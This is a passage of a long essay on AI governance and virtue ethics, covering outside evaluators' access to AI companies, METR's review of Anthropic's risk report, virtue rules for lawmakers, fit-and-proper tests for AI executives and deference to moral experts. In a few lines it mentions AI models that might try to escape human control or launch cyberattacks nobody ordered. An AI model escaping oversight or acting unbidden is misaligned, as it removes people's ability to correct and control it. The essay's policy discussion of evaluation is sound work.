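Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily embedded evaluators, but points out that Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports. It could also keep out a warning that only an employee could give, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

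The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because a company may use its most capable model for its own research long before selling it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2023, though, what the board knew was only part of the problem. The board acted on what it believed but couldn't keep its decision in place.

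Outside checks have already revealed things that trusting a developer would not have. On 20 October METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August report. As 春夏冬 describes it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to block the review, which METR began under older terms, but didn't remove a word. This is good evidence of the company's character, and the public has it only because METR did the review.

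Some critics think METR is the wrong organisation to do the checking. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that its staff are too close to Anthropic's. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank supervision a malicious lie, and the October review is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR won't criticise its friends. But his complaint that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it means METR is in a weaker position than the board that dismissed Altman.

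Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, METR's conclusions rest largely on its staff's judgement, and the public must trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't gain from a launch. But Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that other researchers can argue with it and develop standards. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

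The dispute over Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of the company's research speed shows why this question matters. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full version. On 4 December Pip White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused. She wrote that the redacted material could speed up other developers, and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

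A careful company trying to control the pace of frontier AI development could honestly say it was withholding the report to avoid speeding up its competitors. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. He asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. If the committee kept the report confidential, competitors would learn nothing from it, so Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse again.

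## Can an ethics of character guide public policy at all?

Legislators write general rules for people they will never meet, and many philosophers doubt that an ethics of character can help them much. For example, a parliamentary committee may suspect that a company is using safety as an excuse for secrecy, but a law has to work whether or not the suspicion is correct.

Louden (1984), in *On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics*, argued that people expect an ethical theory to help them decide what they ought to do, and that virtue ethics offers very little help. Two of his other points matter more for law than for private life. A community has to forbid some acts no matter who does them, and a description of good character doesn't list those acts. The groups in a large modern society also admire different virtues, so they need shared rules more than the citizens of a small Greek city did.

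### Rules made from virtues and vices

Rosalind Hursthouse replies that every virtue yields an instruction and every vice a prohibition, such as "do what is honest" or "do not do what is uncharitable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "v-rules" and notes that the vices are especially useful because people have so many words for them. Someone who avoids being short-sighted, presumptuous, hypocritical, grasping or feckless will rule out many plans.

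These rules settle some questions about AI policy. A minister is dishonest if she tells parliament that all is well after seeing an alarming test result, unjust if she exempts a company because it employs her friends, and short-sighted if she writes a law that suits only today's models. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in the two years that a bill might take to become law.

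But the rules don't settle how fast to build. Suppose two ministers are equally honest and careful, and neither owns shares in an AI company. Both believe that a two-year delay would halve the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. Both also accept Carlsmith's threshold of 0.75 percentage points per year of delay, so a two-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 1.5 points.

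The first minister puts the risk at 1 per cent, so she expects the delay to remove half a percentage point and votes to go ahead. The second puts it at 20 per cent, so he expects the delay to remove ten points and votes to wait. The threshold for voting to wait is a risk of 3 per cent. Both ministers are already prudent, so telling them to be prudent won't help. Their policies differ because they estimate the risk differently, and they can't derive that estimate from any virtue.

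Consequentialism and duty-based ethics don't supply it either, so the objection applies to them too. However, the 3 per cent threshold came from comparing expected deaths, which is a consequentialist method. A virtuous minister can use that method, but then the comparison determines the policy, and her virtue mainly affects how honestly and carefully she makes the comparison.

That can still change the law she supports. A prudent minister who finds that an equally careful colleague disagrees with her by a factor of twenty would look for a law that depends less on which of them is right. For example, the law could impose the two-year delay only if a model failed specified tests. She would expect the delay never to happen and her colleague would expect it soon, but both could vote for the bill.

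McElreath (2018), in *Contemporary virtue ethics and action-guiding objections*, distinguishes at least four versions of the objection that virtue ethics fails to guide action. One concerns moral dilemmas. For example, kindness to a dying patient favours developing powerful AI quickly, while prudence favours testing it more. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that duties conflict in the same way, and that a wise person will see that some of these conflicts are only apparent. A more limited AI system might find a cure for the patient, and then nobody would have to choose between kindness and prudence. If no such system can, the conflict is real, and a theory that seemed to remove it would be misleading.

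### Laws for people who aren't wise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how moral philosophers once hoped to write a code that even a person without virtue could understand and apply. Virtue ethicists thought this was unrealistic, because applying any rule well takes judgement. A legislator can't abandon that aim so easily, since the law has to bind people with poor judgement too.

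Laws contain some of the vocabulary of virtue, such as "reasonable care", "good faith" and "recklessness". These terms work well for driving because courts have judged thousands of careless drivers, but they would work less well in a bare ban on "reckless training of AI models". Companies would have to guess what the ban meant, and a court might not tell them until after a disaster. A fixed limit on the computing used in training would be much clearer, but it could miss a dangerous model that needed less.

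Anthropic faced a similar choice between rules and judgement when it decided how to guide its own models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when an individual's judgement may not be robust enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate the decision if there were no firm commitments.

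Anthropic wrote these criteria for AI models, but they all apply to companies racing to build superintelligence. A mistake could kill everyone. Hurry can affect the judgement of decent people, as the seminary experiment suggests. A company without fixed limits also gives its investors a reason to keep asking for exceptions. By these criteria, governments should give frontier developers firm rules on the gravest risks and leave more to their judgement where mistakes would do little harm.

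Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025), in *Virtue in the Machine*, start from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. They think Aristotelian ethics can guide the design of low-risk systems but is poorly suited to systems for border control or justice. At a border, national security can conflict with the duty to protect asylum seekers, and people must define an AI system's goal in advance because it can't deliberate about its ultimate goals as a person can. Gounaris and colleagues would still use Aristotelian ethics to evaluate high-risk systems afterwards, and they propose a "Seal of Excellence" to encourage people to use AI virtuously. Evaluating a system afterwards is sensible for border control, where operators can correct the system, but it would come too late for a system whose first serious failure was fatal.

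### Advice for an unwise civilisation

In 2003 the philosopher Robert Johnson raised a different objection, about people who know they have faults. He imagines a habitual liar who wants to reform and keeps a list of his lies so that he can reflect on them. This seems to be just what he ought to do. But Hursthouse judges right action by what a virtuous person would do, and a virtuous person would never keep such a list because she has no lies to record.

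McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, compares an incomplete virtue ethics to a system of logic that can't prove every logical truth. The theory may be right about good people and still leave out duties the rest of us have. His example is an intemperate man who should stay out of the ice-cream aisle, although a temperate shopper could walk down it safely.

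Askell and Carlsmith raise the same problem for a whole civilisation. They write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. They say Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions, and they apologise to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may be suffering, if it can be harmed. But a country already in a commercial race can't work out what to do just from knowing that a wise civilisation wouldn't have started one.

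Anthropic's position is only partly like the liar's. The liar is in trouble because of his own past conduct, but a virtuous company could find itself in a race that others had started, so we can still use Hursthouse's test and ask what such a company would do. Coxon thinks it would leave the race. Anthropic does resemble the liar to the extent that its founders helped to start the race when they were at OpenAI, as do governments that could have acted earlier.

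Tiberius answers Johnson in *How to Think About Virtue and Right* by proposing that we judge actions by a virtuous person's reasons. An honest person cares about treating others with respect, and the liar can keep his list for the same reason. McAleer objects that people can share a reason and behave very differently. In the television series *Dexter*, a serial killer murders criminals while his sister works as a police detective, and both want justice and a safer city. In AI, people who want to halt development and people who want to speed it up can both say they are trying to save lives.

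In *What About Ought?*, van Zyl (2011) gives more practical advice. She says people with serious faults should concentrate on avoiding what a vicious person would do. She considers a man with malicious or cowardly desires who is invited to a party. A virtuous guest would think how lovely it would be to see everyone, but this man should think that he will probably drink too much, steal something or lose his temper. Similarly, a company that knows it cuts corners as a deadline approaches shouldn't announce a launch date until it has finished its tests, though a more disciplined company could safely announce one earlier.

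McAleer develops a similar idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, that an action is wrong if a fully vicious agent would characteristically do it. A vicious agent wouldn't try to improve, so failing to try is wrong, and the liar has a duty to reform after all.

A government could use this test more easily than an ideal of wisdom. A vicious civilisation would hide accidents, let the richest companies write the rules and punish employees who gave warnings. A flawed civilisation that wants to do better therefore needs compulsory accident reports, independent regulators and protection for whistleblowers, much as the liar needs his list. A perfectly wise one might need none of them. James Madison made a similar point in 1788 when he defended the checks in the US constitution: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." But avoiding vice still leaves many policies open, so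 the two ministers can disagree without either being vicious.

McAleer also suggests that some acts are wrong but good to do. His example is a smoker who cuts down from two packs a day to half a pack. The smoker shouldn't smoke at all, but his progress deserves praise. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong at any speed could likewise welcome a law that slows development and still hold that slow development is wrong. But if the praise is for progress, it should stop once companies settle permanently at the slower speed.

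### The state and the good life

Liberal philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls held that a state shouldn't base its laws on the view that one way of life is better than another. Its citizens include monks, gamblers and people who would happily stop working, and a law that forces them all to live by one group's ideal doesn't treat them as equals.

Aristotle says in the *Politics* that a community that only stops its members from wronging one another is an alliance, not a true city, and he expects lawmakers to make citizens good by forming their habits. Modern admirers of his ethics are often uneasy about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it isn't clear that virtue ethics will grow into a "virtue politics", and that neither Plato nor Aristotle looks like an attractive source of political insight. Aristotle, for example, would have kept women and manual workers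 out of government.

State neutrality between ways of life counts against some arguments about AI much more than others. A monk and a gambler both need to stay alive, so a state can restrict AI to prevent extinction, or speed it up to cure deadly diseases, without preferring either way of life. But Ober and Tasioulas rank nursing above golf in their defence of work, and a golfer might ask why the law should enforce that opinion. Leo XIV's teaching about human limits isn't neutral either, and neither is Andreessen's contempt for people who want only comfort.

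These people can all support the same policies for other reasons. Someone who wants to limit AI to tools, for example, can cite Aguirre's arguments about danger and the concentration of power. So neutrality restricts the reasons a government may give more than the policies it may adopt.

An Aristotelian can reply that no government can be neutral about a technology that changes everyone's life. If a government lets machines take over nearly all work, people who wanted a working life lose it, even if the state took no position on whether such a life is good. Liberals usually answer that the state's reasons must be neutral, but that it can't promise its policies will have neutral effects. That is a fair defence of inaction on a pastime such as golf, but it is less convincing when inaction would also determine how everyone has to live.

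The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a compromise. She uses Aristotelian ideas to argue that a state should give people real opportunities to live well but leave them free to decline. On this view, a government might keep some worthwhile work available without making anyone do it. Similarly, people with a right to a human decision could choose to accept a machine's instead. The compromise isn't completely neutral, because taxpayers who don't value those opportunities would still have to pay for them, but it is much less demanding than making citizens good.

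### Would you rather have a good regulator or fewer crashes?

A sceptic could also ask who should run the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A candidate might have unshakeable honesty, integrity and fairness but not think hard about consequences. Passengers care whether planes crash, not whether the head of the agency is admirable, so someone who coldly calculates consequences seems a better choice.

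A virtue ethicist should answer that the first candidate isn't virtuous, because someone who takes charge of air safety and doesn't think about crashes is reckless. The calculator may also be worse than it sounds. If its only aim is to prevent crashes, it can achieve that by grounding every plane. A good regulator needs the practical wisdom to understand what flying is for and how much risk is worth taking for it.

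The sceptic could still propose judging regulators by their records, counting both crashes and flights. This works badly when disasters are rare. Suppose that under a good regulator there is a fatal airliner crash once every ten years on average, and under a bad one once every five years. If crashes happen independently, the chances of getting through a four-year term without one are

good regulator: e^(−4/10) ≈ 0.67

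bad regulator: e^(−4/5) ≈ 0.45

Nearly half of the bad regulators would leave office with a perfect record.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. An honest employee could have exposed the problem before the first crash, when the plane's safety record couldn't yet have shown it. The FAA had also let Boeing's staff do much of the work of certifying its planes, so the case supports checking what people say as well as wanting them to be honest.

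It would be hard to judge an AI regulator by results, because the worst disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. A government has to judge the regulator beforehand, by how she tests models, handles bad news and responds to pressure. That is partly a judgement of character, but its purpose is still to prevent the disaster.

### Restraint that doesn't wait for others

Some consequentialists have their own reasons to want people to have better characters. Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, bases his argument on climate change and other global environmental problems. He calls utilitarianism a "universal emulator" because it requires people to think in whatever way brings about the best outcome, even if that means borrowing from Aristotle.

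One person's emissions make hardly any difference to the climate, and whether cutting them is worthwhile seems to depend on what everyone else does. If each person calculates separately and expects the others to keep emitting, each will keep emitting too. Jamieson thinks the best results come from people whose restraint generally doesn't depend on how others behave. To act that way, they need character traits that move them to act without calculating afresh each time.

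AI companies can reason their way into the same trap. Suppose there are ten companies, and each one that holds back deprives the public of 2 units of benefit. One company holding back alone prevents 1 unit of harm, but all ten holding back together prevent 50. A company that expects the others to continue will continue as well, since holding back would lose 2 units of benefit to prevent 1 unit of harm. But if all ten held back, the public would lose 20 units of benefit and avoid 50 units of harm.

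The comparison with climate change is imperfect. My neighbour doesn't start driving faster if I cycle to work, but a careless AI company may take the lead if a careful one stops, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. In that case, a company that held back whatever its rivals did could make the world more dangerous. It would do better to be reliably cooperative, which means being ready to stop if the others will and honest about whether it has stopped. Jamieson remarks that writers on the virtues have surprisingly neglected cooperativeness.

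His argument works better for honesty than for unilateral restraint. A company that reports a dangerous result helps others avoid the same mistake, whether or not they are equally honest, unless the report also helps them build faster. The argument also works for officials, since a limit on AI development will have little effect if inspectors ignore violations whenever they think inspectors in other countries are doing so.

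Dieveney (2024), in *The Utilitarian's Global Warming Problem (Why Utilitarians Should Be Social Identity Theorists)*, argues that Jamieson's "green virtues" don't adequately meet the ethical challenges of global warming. Other critics say that people would take too long to acquire these virtues, and that governments should rely on votes and penalties. The objection about time is even stronger for AI, which is advancing much faster than people acquire practical wisdom. A legislature that waited for developers to become more virtuous would probably act too late. It can pass a law much sooner, though it will still need some honest people to enforce it.

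### Testing a law by its targets

Christine Swanton's theory is easier to apply to a law than theories that depend on a virtuous person's choices or motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Slote explains even the justice of a law in terms of motives. But the US Congress has 535 voting members, who may vote for the same bill out of concern, ambition or fear of losing their seats. A law can hit the targets of the virtues, as Swanton's theory requires, even if its supporters had mixed motives.

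In her theory, each virtue responds to some feature of a situation, and does so in its own way. Generosity responds to a chance to benefit someone by promoting that benefit, while courage responds to a threat by defending what is under threat. Suppose a bill says that no company may release a model more capable than any now available until it has spent six months on specified safety tests. The bill could hit or miss several targets:

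| Virtue | What it responds to | Target | How the bill could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prudence** | Signs of danger, such as cyberattacks nobody ordered | A lower risk of disaster | The tests don't detect the dangerous behaviour |
| **Benevolence** | Patients who need new treatments | Cures that reach them soon | Patients wait six months and the model is no safer |
| **Justice** | Unequal burdens and power | Similar burdens for similar risks | Only the largest companies can afford the tests |
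| **Honesty** | The public's need for the truth | An accurate account of the results | Companies choose which results to publish |

Whether the bill is right then depends on which of Swanton's thresholds we use. Hardly any law would be right if it had to be the best one possible. If a law only had to avoid being vicious overall, a harmless one that achieved nothing would count as right. "Good enough" seems the most sensible standard for a legislature, which has to choose among bills that can win a majority.

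The two ministers might still disagree about whether this bill was good enough. The one who put the risk at 1 per cent would think that prudence could achieve little and that the bill would do real harm to patients. The test makes it harder for either of them to forget about justice or honesty, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

### Fit and proper people

Financial regulators already put judgements of character into practice. In many countries, people who want to run a bank have to pass a "fit and proper person" test. Britain tightened its version in 2016, after the financial crisis, and it works roughly like this:

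1. A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive first satisfies itself that the candidate is suitable. It checks for a criminal record and asks previous employers for references.
2. The bank applies to the regulators with a statement of what the candidate will be responsible for. Normally she can't start until they approve her.
3. The regulators consider her honesty, integrity and reputation, her competence, and whether her own finances are sound. They may interview her.
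4. If the bank later breaks the rules in an area she is responsible for, they can penalise her if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.
5. If she turns out to be unfit, they can ban her from the industry.

The test works well for some kinds of dishonesty. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, decided to ban Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a letter to the regulator that was misleading about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulator could compare the letter with the facts, so it didn't need a theory of Staley's whole character.

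The test is worse at predicting who will do a job well. In 2010 an earlier British regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, to chair the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. The regulator also sometimes draws broad conclusions from narrow evidence. In 2014 it banned an asset manager, Jonathan Burrows, for repeatedly dodging his train fare.

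US law similarly lets federal regulators block the purchase of a bank if they doubt the competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or the proposed managers. But the five elements that Amodei asked Congress to put into AI legislation don't include a test of the people in charge. The four measures in the White House accord don't include one either, although a board committee could in principle look into a chief executive's character.

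A frontier AI law could require the chief executive, the head of safety and the chair of the board to pass such a test before their company trained a model above a certain capability. The regulator could look at whether they had told earlier evaluators the truth, kept their public promises and protected employees who raised concerns. This would turn several of Hursthouse's rules into conditions for holding a job. Competence would be much harder to test, since no one has managed a superintelligence. Passing wouldn't show that a candidate would stay careful in a race. It also wouldn't show that anyone should build the model, because an honest and capable person can still run a project that is too dangerous.

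A government could also abuse the test by declaring its critics unfit. The law would therefore need written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal to an independent court. Bankers in Britain can appeal to a tribunal, as Staley did. The tribunal upheld his ban, but the regulator had to prove its case.

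## Should policymakers defer to moral authorities?

A legislator who can't work out the right AI policy could ask someone wiser. Suppose an honest senator has heard the evidence on a bill to prohibit superintelligence but can't decide how to vote. An ethicist she respects, or her bishop, tells her that superintelligence must not be built. Should she vote for the bill because he thinks so?

His judgement may partly reflect how dangerous he thinks the technology is, and the senator would do better to ask people who study AI about that. Suppose, then, that the two agree about the danger, but she still doesn't know whether it would be right to run the risk. If she adopts his view simply because she thinks his moral judgement is better than hers, she is doing what philosophers call pure moral deference.

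### The argument for asking someone wiser

Virtue ethics seems to recommend deference. Aristotle defines the mean by the judgement of a person of practical wisdom. *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass* quotes his remark that a virtuous person sees what is true in every situation, "being like a carpenter's rule or measure". The argument goes like this:

1. The right policy is the one a practically wise person would choose.
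2. The senator isn't fully wise, and she knows it.
3. The ethicist is wiser than she is.
4. His judgement is therefore more likely to be right than hers, and she should adopt it.

Aristotle comes close to endorsing deference to moral authorities. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that people should listen to those who are old, experienced or practically wise even when they offer no proof, because experience has taught them to see correctly. In Book I, he quotes the poet Hesiod, who thought it best to work everything out for oneself and good to follow sound advice, and who considered people who did neither useless.

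In virtue ethics, people learn by example, and a learner has to follow an exemplar for a while before she can explain why he acts as he does. She follows him to develop her own judgement. That takes years, so a senator who has to vote this week cannot develop it in time.

### Recognising the wise

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the ethicist is wiser. To know that, the senator must rely on the same judgement she doesn't trust to decide the vote. Pericles, Aristotle's model of practical wisdom, led Athens into a war with Sparta that it eventually lost. The Athenians fined him in the war's second year and soon re-elected him general. If people who had watched him govern for decades couldn't decide how wise he was, a senator can hardly be sure about an ethicist she has met twice. Bonicalzi adds in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that theories that treat virtuous people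 as moral experts struggle to get beyond outdated or local ideas of moral excellence.

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, believes that moral questions have correct answers and that deferring to others about them is no worse in principle than deferring about physics. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she described the practical difficulty. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by going outside, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes, without knowing any meteorology or shoemaking. But when a utilitarian such as Peter Singer disagrees with a Kantian such as Christine Korsgaard, a listener can only use her own moral judgement to decide which is more reliable. Someone with poor judgement will tend to choose experts who share her mistakes, although she needs a good expert more than anyone.

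Qualifications don't solve the problem of identifying moral experts. Singer has proposed that moral experts must reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course could meet this standard, and that professors who far exceed it still disagree with one another. Cholbi argues that a moral expert must know and use the correct moral theory. If so, a policymaker would have to know which theory is correct before she could tell who the experts are.

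A senator deciding whether to defer to an ethicist could look at the ethicist's record. McGrath suggests that if I have often disagreed with you and usually come round to your view, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree. This test works well for a friend but less well for a church. The Catholic Church, for example, rejects IVF. If the senator thinks IVF has done great good, she will count that against her bishop's reliability, while a colleague who thinks IVF is wrong will count it in his favour.

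McGrath thinks people have some evidence. Unrest in a society, for example, is some sign that the society is unjust. But people get that kind of evidence only after trying a policy, which may be too late with superintelligence.

In her academic work, McGrath has also argued that people have no reason to think they are less likely to be wrong about controversial moral questions than those who disagree with them. Sherman, in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can already claim an advantage over their opponents. Nobody has an advantage that clear on superintelligence. If McGrath is right, listening to the ethicist should make the senator less confident in her own view, but listening to his critics should then make her less confident in the ethicist's view.

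### Do ethicists do any better?

A senator doesn't need to settle what is right to check whether ethicists live by their own principles. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked nearly 600 professors in five US states what they thought about everyday moral questions and how they behaved. The group included ethicists, other philosophers, and professors in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent them emails that appeared to come from students, to see who would answer.

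| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly** | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| **Had eaten it at their last evening meal** | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| **Emails answered** | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The ethicists had much stricter opinions about meat than professors outside philosophy, but they didn't clearly behave differently and were no better at answering students. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of questions, although this time they reported eating less meat.

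When Pierson and Gibert raised findings of this kind, McGrath compared ethicists to doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose knowledge of medicine nobody doubts. This is a good reply if the senator only wants an expert on moral arguments, but it is less useful to a virtue ethicist. Aristotle thinks nobody can be practically wise without being good, so on his view professors can know a great deal about ethics without being the people whose judgement defines the mean.

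In 2012 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman also tested whether philosophers' moral judgements depend on something that shouldn't matter, the order in which they read problems. They gave pairs of problems to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. In one problem, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, he has to push someone in front of it. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and also changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

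If judgements about superintelligence work in the same way, the ethicist's verdict might depend on whether he had just been reading about cancer patients or about cyberattacks. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments, notes the reply that the results may not apply well to the people and situations we care about most. An ethicist who has thought about AI for ten years is certainly in a different position from someone meeting a puzzle for the first time. But in a second experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, published in 2015, philosophers who said they were experts on the issues in question were just as susceptible. Asking participants to stop and think about other ways of describing the case didn't help either.

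These studies are a reason not to give an ethicist's unexplained verdict much extra weight, though they don't show that ethicists have worse judgement than other people. They matter much less for an ethicist's arguments, which the senator can examine regardless of how the ethicist behaves.

### What a verdict leaves out

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks there is a further problem with relying on someone's verdict, even if he is reliable. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, grants that people can learn moral truths by being told them, but denies that they usually gain moral understanding that way. To understand why something is wrong, a person has to grasp the reasons. Hills describes this as a set of six abilities. Suppose superintelligence must not be built because it would expose everyone to a grave risk they haven't accepted. If the senator understood this, she could:

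- follow the ethicist's explanation
- explain it in her own words
- reach the conclusion herself when someone gave her the reason
- reach the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason
- supply the reason when someone gave her the conclusion
- supply the reason in a similar case.

People develop these abilities through practice, so the ethicist can't simply hand them to the senator. She will need them as soon as somebody amends the bill. One amendment might let the armed forces build superintelligence, and another might let anyone build it if a referendum approved. If the ethicist objected because people hadn't accepted the risk, the referendum might meet his objection, but the military exemption wouldn't. If he objected because human beings shouldn't create their own replacements, a referendum would make no difference. She can't tell from "It must not be built" which reason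 he had. She could ask him about every amendment, but then an unelected ethicist would be doing her job.

Hills also thinks that an act done on someone else's word lacks moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. The senator's constituents may not care much about this, since they will live under the law whether or not her vote for it was admirable.

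People have reason to care whether a policymaker will stand by her decision. Robert Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that people may almost always do better to defer when they can't easily find out for themselves what is right, but he thinks something is still missing. As Hills summarises his view, a moral belief taken on trust may have no connection with a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. A senator who voted for a ban because she trusted someone else's moral judgment might find it hard to defend when a company threatened to close a data centre in her state.

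Hills doesn't reject deference altogether. She discusses an example from Karen Jones about Peter, a man who opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks that when women he knows tell him another man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. A senator whose campaigns depend on donations from AI companies may be in a similar position. If several thoughtful people without such a stake tell her that a plan is indefensible, and she alone sees nothing wrong with it, she has good reason to doubt her own view.

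### Deferring to avoid doing wrong

David Enoch defends deference more boldly in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. He agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, but argues that it would be self-indulgent to wrong other people in order to make up one's own mind.

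Suppose the senator gets questions like this one right 70 per cent of the time, and the ethicist 90 per cent. By deferring to him, she cuts her risk of doing wrong from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If the wrong is endangering 8 billion people, that reduction surely matters more than the quality of her own understanding.

But she doesn't know that he is right 90 per cent of the time. If she thinks it just as likely that he does no better than a coin toss, the chance that he is right is

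0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

In that case, she gains nothing by deferring. Enoch's principle is sound, but its usefulness depends on how well she can recognise an expert, and McGrath thinks experts are hard to recognise.

The senator can also find respected people on the other side. Bostrom, who has thought about the ethics of superintelligence for over twenty years, could tell her how much people now alive would lose from a long delay. Paulina Sliwa, another defender of moral testimony whom Hills discusses, thinks it is unreasonable to take anyone's word on a controversial question, moral or not. She sees nothing wrong with taking a friend's word that a remark was unkind, but a ban on superintelligence is far more controversial.

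A legislator has a reason not to defer to moral authorities, because voters chose her to make this decision and can remove her if they dislike it. McGrath warns against confusing two kinds of authority. Some people have authority because they know best, as physicists do about physics, and others because they get to decide. When a government gives an ethics committee the power to approve or reject projects, people can easily assume that its members have better moral judgement than everyone else.

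Enoch's argument still gives the senator a reason to take the ethicist seriously. If a careful person is convinced that a bill is gravely wrong, the senator may have missed something, and she should find out what it is before she votes. If she can't find out in time and one of her options is irreversible, she could vote to postpone the decision.

### The feast and the house

Aristotle didn't think a city should simply hand its decisions to its wisest member. In Book III, chapter 11 of the *Politics*, he suggests that many people, none of them outstanding, may judge better together than a few good people do, because each has some share of virtue and practical wisdom. He compares them to a feast to which many contribute, which can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. He says they also judge music and poetry better, because different people appreciate different parts and together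 they appreciate the whole. On AI policy, a nurse, a soldier and a man waiting for a new drug might each notice something that an ethicist would overlook.

Aristotle then considers the objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient well. He answers that in some crafts the maker isn't the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder does, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. He concludes that ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account, though he wouldn't let them hold the highest offices individually. He also doubts that the argument applies to every crowd.

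In their white paper, Ober and Tasioulas go further and deny that there is any class of experts in ethics. Their account of human nature helps to explain why, since they think people learn what is good for human beings partly from biology, but also from common opinion, history, literature and art, and no profession has a monopoly on those. They call participatory democracy the form of organisation "most capable of identifying and advancing common goods". Aristotle's ethics depends on the idea that some people are wiser than others, so the denial of a class of experts is more plausible if it means that no degree, office or ordination reliably identifies the wiser people.

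Both arguments run into trouble when the public is badly informed, because combining many people's judgments doesn't correct an error that most of them share. Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to allow superintelligence. AI companies have kept their worst test results secret, and most voters wrongly believe that engineers could always switch the system off. If each of 1,001 voters had an independent 55 per cent chance of judging correctly, the majority would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the false belief reduces each voter's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. Real voters don't judge independently, so these figures exaggerate both effects.

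The house is a poor comparison here too. A resident judges a house well because she has lived in it, and nobody has lived with superintelligence. Even a resident may not know about dangerous wiring until it starts a fire. The comparison works better for AI systems already in use. Someone whose benefit claim was refused by one of these systems may know things about it that its designers don't.

This favours publishing the test results rather than handing the decision to an ethicist, who may have read the same misleading reports as everyone else. A legislature could also put the question to one of the randomly selected panels that Ober and Tasioulas propose, and give its members time to question the ethicist, the bishop and the engineers. If the results have to stay secret and the senator is one of the few people who have seen them, she should vote on what she knows rather than simply follow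 the opinion polls. She should also explain as much of what she knows as she can.

### A pope's reasons

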